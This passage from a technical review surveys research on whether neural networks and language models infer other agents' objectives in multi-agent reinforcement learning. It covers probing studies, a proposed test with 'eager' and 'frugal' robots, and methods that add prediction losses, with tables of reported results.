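Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) ran the only one of these experiments that varied another player's payoffs, reported in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. They had three openly available language models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, play repeated games with two actions per player. The models received the history of play as text. The researchers then tested whether linear probes could identify the opponent's type from the activations just before the model chose its next action.

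In the easiest version, the prompt described two possible opponents by how often they chose each action. Probes of the larger models identified the right opponent more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When each opponent's action frequencies differed between "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest version, the two possible opponents differed in their payoffs, so a model had to compute how each would play in equilibrium and compare this with the history. Accuracy was no better than in the second version and sometimes close to chance.

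The payoff version tests inference of a hidden objective, though the prompt made this easier by listing both candidates. Sobotka and colleagues compared their probes with linear predictors trained on the raw facts in the prompt. These predictors did nearly as well as the probes on an opponent's action frequencies, which only require counting, but stayed near chance on the opponent's type. So where the probes did identify types, the models had done some of the inference themselves.

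The larger models chose the best reply to the true opponent most often in the payoff version, even though their activations revealed least about the opponent's type in that version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the history and their own payoffs, without representing the type.

They also tested whether the decoded beliefs changed as Bayes' rule requires. If $b_t$ is the belief after round $t$, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ give the probabilities of the opponent's action $a_t$ under the two types, then

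$$\log\frac{b_t(1)}{b_t(2)} - \log\frac{b_{t-1}(1)}{b_{t-1}(2)} = \log\frac{\pi_1(a_t)}{\pi_2(a_t)}$$

In the earlier red-seeker example, each move towards red multiplies the odds by four, so the right-hand side is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ whether the move is robot 2's first or its tenth. In the language models, the correlation between the two sides fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. Llama's later updates were also too small. A probe can therefore find accurate information about a type even when the network does not update that information as Bayes' rule requires.

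Adding a probe's direction to the activations had only a modest effect. In about 70% of trials in the repeated games, it moved the models' choices towards those they would make against the corresponding opponent, compared with 50% expected by chance. Yet a simple program that chose the best reply to the decoded belief about the opponent's strategy would have earned more than the model did in about 95% of games. A network can therefore use far less of the information than a probe can decode from it.

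### Networks trained to estimate value

None of these studies probed a centralised critic. No published study seems to have probed one, with or without attention, for information about another agent's objective. Poupart and colleagues recommend linear probes for tracking what agents learn during training.

The nearest substitute comes from neuroscience. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) trained recurrent networks to estimate future reward in tasks originally designed for mice. In one task, a reward followed an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds in 90% of trials and never came in the other 10%, so the longer the wait, the more likely it was that no reward would come. Like a critic, the networks learned only from temporal-difference errors in their value estimates.

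Hennig and colleagues computed the correct Bayesian belief over the task's 25 hidden states and tried to reconstruct it from each network's activity with a linear formula. The reconstruction explained 67% of the variation in the belief for trained networks and 41% for networks with random weights, so well over half of what it explained required no training.

Another task had a hidden variable that worked much like another agent's type. Rewards were either small or large, and the size was redrawn every five trials without any signal. The networks' activity settled into a different state for each reward size, so they had learned to track the current size.

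But a network did not need to represent the full belief to estimate value well. In the odour task, networks with only two units learned accurate values, though their activity revealed much less about the belief than that of larger networks. A critic in which a probe finds no belief about another agent's objective might therefore still estimate value as well as one that has such a belief.

### A decisive test

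Researchers can use the eager and frugal robots to test whether a centralised critic infers objectives. Before each episode, a random draw makes robot 2 eager or frugal with equal probability, and only robot 2's actor receives the result. The researchers would have to remove the preference vector from the critic's copy of robot 2's observation. Robot 1 also needs its own critic, which must be trained only on robot 1's rewards and have a memory of what both robots have done.

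Each episode has two rounds, and robot 2 keeps the same objective in both. As before, an eager robot goes to red nine times in ten in the far-red layout, and a frugal one goes twice in ten. In the near-red layout, both types go to red equally often. After the first round, the robots return to their starting positions. The second round always uses the far-red layout, and robot 1 earns 10 points if the robots end up at different landmarks. Robot 1 commits to a landmark while robot 2 waits, so nothing in the current step reveals robot 2's type.

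| First round | Probability that robot 2 is eager | Best estimate for robot 1 choosing blue |
|---|---|---|
| Far-red layout, robot 2 went to red | 0.82 | 7.7 |
| Far-red layout, robot 2 went to blue | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| Near-red layout, robot 2 went to red | 0.50 | 5.5 |

In the top row, for example, robot 2 goes to red again with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 ≈ 0.77, which makes blue worth 7.7 points. A critic that ignores the first round would output 5.5 every time. If robot 2's objective had leaked into the critic's inputs, the critic would output 9 for an eager robot and 2 for a frugal one, even after the near-red layout. The value estimates would therefore be enough to distinguish inference from averaging and from leakage without a probe.

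The critic might instead have learned a narrower rule, such as "a robot that went to the far landmark will do so again". Some test episodes should therefore use a second-round layout that did not appear in training. With blue far away and red close by, both types of robot should choose red, but a critic that had learned only the narrow rule would predict that an eager robot will go to blue.

A linear probe could then be trained to predict robot 2's type from the critic's memory at the start of the second round. After the far-red layout, even a perfect reasoner would be right only 85% of the time. After the near-red layout, nothing should beat 50%, so a higher score would reveal a leak. The same probe should also be trained on the raw history of both robots, on an untrained critic with the same architecture, and on a critic trained in a game where robot 2 has no effect on robot 1's return.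 If this last critic's memory contains just as much information about the type, the information is not there because the critic needed it to estimate value.

A probe of a critic might succeed by reading the value estimate rather than the partner's type. A high estimate goes with an eager partner when robot 1 chooses blue, but with a frugal one when it chooses red. To check for this in layers that also receive robot 1's action, researchers could train the probe on episodes where robot 1 chooses blue and test it on episodes where robot 1 chooses red. A probe that reads the type would still be right up to 85% of the time, while the accuracy of one that reads only the value could fall to 15% because its answers would be reversed.

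To test whether the critic uses this information, researchers would shift its memory along the probe's direction, from "eager" towards "frugal". If the shift matched the difference between the first two rows of the table, the estimate for blue should fall from 7.7 to 2.8 and the estimate for red should rise from 2.3 to 7.2. A change that lowered every estimate could not produce both results. A random shift of the same size should affect the estimates much less, and neither estimate should change much in a layout where both types behave alike.

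The last part of the test would introduce unfamiliar partners, such as robots from separate training runs, robots with preference vectors between the eager and frugal ones, and robots that always go to one landmark. Researchers would compare the critic's estimates with the returns robot 1 actually gets. The estimates would probably lose some accuracy. When Lambrechts and colleagues ran their recurrent networks on increasingly random behaviour, the networks' memory held less information about the correct belief, though it still held some. Researchers would therefore check whether the estimates move in the right direction as a new partner acts, or stay close to the returns expected with the old partners.

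Testing the role of attention requires at least three robots, because with only two, a critic like MAAC's always gives the other robot an attention weight of 1. Researchers could add a third robot whose movements don't affect robot 1's rewards, then train one critic with learned attention weights and another with uniform ones. If both passed the test equally well, memory and varied partners would explain the result better than attention.

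## Training networks explicitly to infer objectives

Training a critic only on reward encourages it to infer another agent's objective only if doing so improves its value estimates. Some researchers instead train the inference directly, by having a network predict something about the other agents and correcting it whenever the prediction is wrong.

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) argue for explicit training in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. They contrast their method with "solving a task and hoping it induces a theory of mind". An agent may solve the task with a simpler rule instead, and it is hard to tell from its success whether it has done so.

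### A second loss

Some methods train a separate network to make the predictions. Others add a prediction loss to the usual reinforcement learning loss, so that one network learns both tasks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}$$

Suppose robot 1's network has an extra output $p$, its estimate of the probability that robot 2 is eager. The simulator chose robot 2's type at random, so it can supply the correct label. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$ if robot 2 is eager and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is frugal. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this loss in training.

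In the far-red layout, 82% of the robots that set off towards red are eager. The average loss on these robots is lowest when the network outputs $p = 0.82$, where it is 0.47, compared with 0.69 for a network that always outputs 0.5. Training therefore pushes the output towards the answer from Bayes' rule, even if robot 1's return doesn't depend on robot 2's type. In the near-red layout the best output is still 0.5, because robot 2's behaviour there doesn't indicate its type, and training on labels doesn't change that.

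The choice of loss also affects what the network learns to output. If the network instead predicts robot 2's weight on landmark points and is trained with squared error, its best output after a move towards red is 0.77, a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.2 that no robot actually has. A network trained this way can estimate the average objective well without outputting a probability for each possible objective.

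### Predicting the objective

*Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2020) trains a belief module alongside the policy. The module takes the partner's past actions as input and outputs probabilities for the partner's private information. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which here equals the cross-entropy loss. The policy takes these probabilities as an input both during and after training.

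One of their tasks, Silent Guide, has a hidden objective. An agent called Listener has to reach one of three landmarks, chosen at random in each episode, but only its partner, Guide, can see which one. Guide cannot send messages, and both agents earn more reward the closer Listener is to that landmark. Listener can find out what earns reward only by watching Guide move.

Guide also got a bonus for movements that would make an observer's belief more accurate. With the bonus, Guide learned to approach the right landmark and Listener learned to follow. Without it, Listener ignored Guide and went to the middle of the three landmarks, much like the failed listeners in the MADDPG experiments. Listener had a belief module in both versions, so the comparison shows that informative behaviour helped, but not whether the prediction itself did.

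Tian and colleagues' experiments with bidding in the card game bridge are relevant to prediction, although the private information is a hand of cards rather than an objective. Agents with a belief module learned to bid better than agents that ignored their partner. The module was more useful when the researchers retrained it as the policies changed than when they trained it only once, at the start. Beliefs about a partner go out of date while the partner is still learning, just as old steps in a replay buffer do.

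Oguntola and colleagues use a variant of physical deception with two landmarks, in which neither the team nor the adversary is told which landmark is the target. A layer in each actor predicts which landmark is the target and, for each team member, a random coefficient that sets how much that member's distance counts towards the team's reward. This layer learns only from the true values, which the simulator provides. The actor uses these predictions and a compressed summary of its observation to choose an action. Another loss discourages the summary from containing the same information as the predictions, to keep the actor from bypassing them.

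In some versions, agents also predict one another's beliefs and earn extra reward for correct predictions. The table shows the average rewards over five training runs.

| Who predicts the target and coefficients | Who also predicts others' beliefs | Team's reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | nobody | 1.889 | −15.32 |
| everyone | nobody | 2.209 | −15.17 |
| everyone | the team | 2.760 | −17.78 |
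| everyone | the adversary | 1.636 | −14.01 |

Predicting the objective raised the team's reward by 0.32 and the adversary's by 0.15. Given the variation that Oguntola and colleagues report, both gains could easily be due to chance. The larger gains came from predicting other agents' beliefs. That version also changes the reward to encourage agents to seek out situations in which the others' beliefs are predictable.

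Only the adversary had to infer the target from behaviour. Team members observed the weighted sum of their own distances to the target, and a few of these sums from different positions would be enough to calculate both the target and the coefficients. The adversary therefore had the hardest inference problem. It also gained least from being trained to solve it, although its opponents were improving at the same time.

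### Predicting behaviour

Many methods predict what another agent will do without explicitly representing what it is rewarded for. An influential early example is the ToMnet from *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), a network that only observes other agents. Given a few past episodes of an unfamiliar agent, it predicts the agent's next action, which object it will end up taking, and where it will spend its time.

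In one experiment, agents moved around a grid with four objects, and each agent had its own fixed rewards for them. ToMnet never received these rewards as inputs or labels. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited its summary of each agent to two numbers, the summaries still separated the agents by their favourite object, even when ToMnet had to predict only the next action.

Another experiment closely resembles the example of the eager and frugal robots. A fifth of the agents incurred a high penalty for every move, so they usually took the nearest object. If an agent had once gone out of its way for a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would do so again from any starting position. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet was less confident that the agent preferred that kind of object and predicted that it would again take something close by. ToMnet had learned which behaviour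 reveals preferences without being trained on preference labels. The task was easier than most, since ToMnet saw the whole grid and these agents planned perfectly.

In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) use predictions to choose how an agent acts with an unfamiliar partner. They argue that an agent trained on reward with many partners tends to learn a single policy that works tolerably with all of them.

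Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it with one of four letters. Bob gains a point for a correct guess, loses one for a wrong guess, and scores 0 if he passes. Each Alice has her own code, and Bob learns the true number after every round, so over 16 rounds he could work out the code. But a random guess loses half a point on average, so always passing is a safe rule that requires no inference. As more Alices were added to the training pool, a single Bob trained with all of them struggled to adapt, while Ni and colleagues' method still adapted well.

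Their main tests use Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup. The method has four steps:

1. They train ten pairs of agents and group together the pairs that play well with one another's members.
2. For each group, they train a policy that cooperates well with it.
3. They train one recurrent network per group, plus a global one for all groups, to predict a partner's next high-level action, such as putting an onion in a particular pot. The loss is cross-entropy, and the labels come from what the partner went on to do.
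4. During play, the system finds the group whose network agrees best with the global one about the current partner, and uses the policy for that group.

With unfamiliar partners, this approach matched or beat a single policy trained on reward in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the agents could see only part of the kitchen. Removing either the prediction-based selection or the grouping lowered the average score. The detail of the labels mattered much less, as predicting 44 high-level actions worked only slightly better than predicting the six basic ones, such as moving left.

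Ni and colleagues varied the partners in these tests by giving each one random bonuses or penalties for events such as picking up a plate, so the partners had different objectives. Each partner's bonuses and penalties amount to a private set of weights on several rewards. The researchers knew these weights and could have trained a network to predict them, but their method predicts actions instead. A partner's objective affects the choice of policy only through the partner's actions.

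### Predicting attention

In *Inverse Attention Agents for Multi-Agent Systems*, Long, Li and colleagues (2025) train agents to infer what their teammates are attending to. Each agent's actor uses attention over possible goals, such as landmarks to cover or opponents to avoid, and the attention weights directly affect which way the agent moves.

Training has three phases. The agent first learns to play using its own attention weights, and the system records these weights and the agent's observations. A second network then learns to predict the recorded weights by minimising the distance between them and its predictions. Finally, the agent applies this network to its teammates' observations and previous actions, and adjusts its own attention weights in response. If a teammate seems to be attending to the red landmark, the agent can learn to shift its attention to the blue one.

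Long and colleagues tested the agents in groups that included agents trained by other methods. The comparison below is between agents with the inference and the same agents without it.

| Game and role | Without inference | With inference |
|---|---|---|
| Spread: cover all landmarks | 283.89 | 404.14 |
| Navigation: cover landmarks as a team | 328.24 | 497.96 |
| Tag: chasing as a team | 67.60 | 109.81 |
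| Adversary: chasing, with individual rewards | 107.93 | 110.15 |

The gains were largest where teammates had to divide up goals. But only the agents with inference received their teammates' past observations and actions, so some of the improvement could come from this extra information. Testing agents that receive the same information without the attention predictions would separate the effect of the information from the effect of the predictions.

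The predictions were almost always right about which goal had the highest weight, but Long and colleagues measured this on agents with the same kind of attention network. In such an agent, the observation determines the weights, so the second network can succeed by copying the first. This amounts to predicting what the agent itself would attend to in its teammate's position, which works well for a similar teammate but poorly for one with different goals. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for agents of the same type. In a small test with five human players, the method did best in four of five roles.

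### Predictions that shape a memory or a critic

Learning to make a prediction can also help by improving the layers that produce it. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) trains each agent's recurrent memory to predict how all the agents will move and how much reward each will earn from then on. Training minimises the squared error between these predictions and the true values, which a central controller supplies. After training, the system discards the prediction layers and keeps the memory.

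The two tests were a football game, with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, and a search for a stationary prey among obstacles.

| Predictions used in training | Football: success rate | Search: steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and future reward | 83.64% | 22.21 |
| Movement only | 72.97% | 24.52 |
| Future reward only | 19.14% | 36.86 |
| Neither | 8.35% | 39.37 |

This is strong evidence that an added prediction can improve play, but much weaker evidence about inferring objectives. An agent's future reward is a single number for how well it will do, not the rule that determines what earns it reward. All the agents in each game also had the same kind of objective, so there was no private one to infer.

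Predicting movement helped far more than predicting reward. Huang and colleagues explain that reward prediction is largely redundant because the critic already estimates the agent's own future reward. They also found that success correlated more strongly with the accuracy of reward predictions (0.55) than with the accuracy of movement predictions (0.41). Agents that play well may therefore predict something accurately even though training them to predict it contributed little.

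*Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and Amato, 2026) has the most direct link to centralised critics. Two robots, one with a microphone and one with a depth camera, search a building for objects that make sounds. The robot with the microphone predicts the position of the nearest target and which kinds of object are making sounds. Its actor and the centralised critic both receive these predictions.

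In a five-bedroom house, the robots succeeded 64.62% of the time with predictions of both position and object categories, and 31.40% with neither. Nearly all the benefit came from the predicted position, since removing the object categories lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points. Both predictions are beliefs about the building, and the robots share one known objective.

The critic also receives the targets' true positions, so the predictions give it no new information about where the targets are. The benefit probably comes from the actors' use of the predictions and from the layers that the actors and critic share. When Liu and colleagues removed the true state from the critic's input, success fell to 0.13%, so the true state mattered even more than the predictions.

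In *From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), several language models answer a question separately, and a coordinating model combines their answers. A small "belief network" for each model turns that model's history into a vector, which sets how random and how repetitive its text may be. Multi-head attention combines the vectors of all the models. Although the paper uses the language of beliefs, its method does not explicitly predict the other agents' objectives.

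Xie and colleagues describe these vectors as beliefs about the other models' behaviour, and the goal as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. But the belief networks train on temporal-difference errors, like an ordinary critic, and no loss compares a vector with what another model did. Removing the attention step lowered scores on three mathematics benchmarks by 3.4 to 8.8 points, which shows that the step is useful but not that the vectors contain beliefs. In their formal account, a model's type is its own history, so there is no private objective to infer either.

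### How the methods compare

| Method | What it learns to predict | Another agent's objective? | True labels needed? | Prediction available when acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabinowitz and colleagues | actions, object taken, positions | not directly, but it can be read from the summary | no, only recorded behaviour | the network only observes |
| Tian and colleagues | private information | yes, in Silent Guide | yes | yes |
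| Oguntola and colleagues | target and reward coefficients | yes | yes | yes |
| Huang and colleagues | movement and future reward | no | yes | no, but the memory it shaped is |
| Long and colleagues | attention to goals | no | only the agent's own weights | yes |
| Ni and colleagues | next high-level action | no | yes, taken from later behaviour | yes |
| Liu and colleagues | position and kind of target | no | yes | yes |
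| Xie and colleagues | expected reward | no | no | no such prediction |

The largest measured gains came from predicting movements, attention and positions. The evidence that the prediction itself improves reward is weakest for the two methods that predict objectives.

The need for labels also affects whether the critic or the actor should learn to predict objectives. If researchers know robot 2's objective during training, they can give it to robot 1's centralised critic, as in AA-MAMORL. Robot 1's actor cannot receive the objective, so it can use a trained prediction instead, and it can still make that prediction after the system discards the critic. If researchers don't know the objective, they can neither give it to the critic nor use it as a label. Training a critic to predict objectives from labels is therefore useful mainly when the critic shares layers with the actors.

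### The case for leaving inference to the reward

One argument for implicit learning is that true labels for objectives are rare outside a simulator. Nobody has a record of the reward function of a human driver or of another company's robot. This is a serious problem for the methods of Tian et al. and Oguntola et al., but much less so for methods that predict behaviour, because the partner's later actions supply the labels. Results from ToMnet suggest that training to predict behaviour can also reveal preferences, provided that the training agents have varied preferences and act on them in ways an observer can distinguish.

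Another objection is that a predicted quantity may have no bearing on reward, so learning it wastes part of the network. Huang and colleagues' two predictions added only about 8% to the training time per epoch, though the agents also learned more slowly at first. They argue that information about teammates is worth keeping even when it doesn't directly affect an agent's own reward, because it can help the agent decide when to communicate. Their results support this for information about movement. Testing it for objectives would require a game in which agents' objectives differ.

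The strongest argument for implicit learning is that sequence models may learn to infer without being explicitly trained to. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Weis and colleagues, one group of agents trained on reward alone, with no prediction loss, and still learned to cooperate when their opponents were varied enough.

But the agents in the same study's second group were trained on prediction. Each used a model that predicted the whole course of a game, including actions, observations and rewards. The model was first trained on games between random programs. To choose an action, the agent shifted the model's predicted probabilities towards actions with higher estimated returns. Training the model needs no labels beyond the record of play, so this method lies somewhere between explicit and implicit inference.

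An agent that is good at working out its opponent's strategy can also end up worse off if the opponent learns to exploit how it responds. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt to its opponent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the adaptive one, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms and taking a larger share of the reward.

Weis and colleagues say that a single agent trained on reward with varied partners learns to adapt to them, while Ni and colleagues say it learns a fixed compromise. The difference between their games may explain the disagreement. The random programs in the prisoner's dilemma follow very simple strategies, while partners in Overcooked can differ in many ways that take longer to notice. Ni and colleagues' single agent did improve as they raised the number of training partners from 5 to 75, but their own method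 improved more. Neither group tested the other's method on its own game. A fair comparison would give two agents the same memory and partners, and train only one of them to predict what those partners do next.
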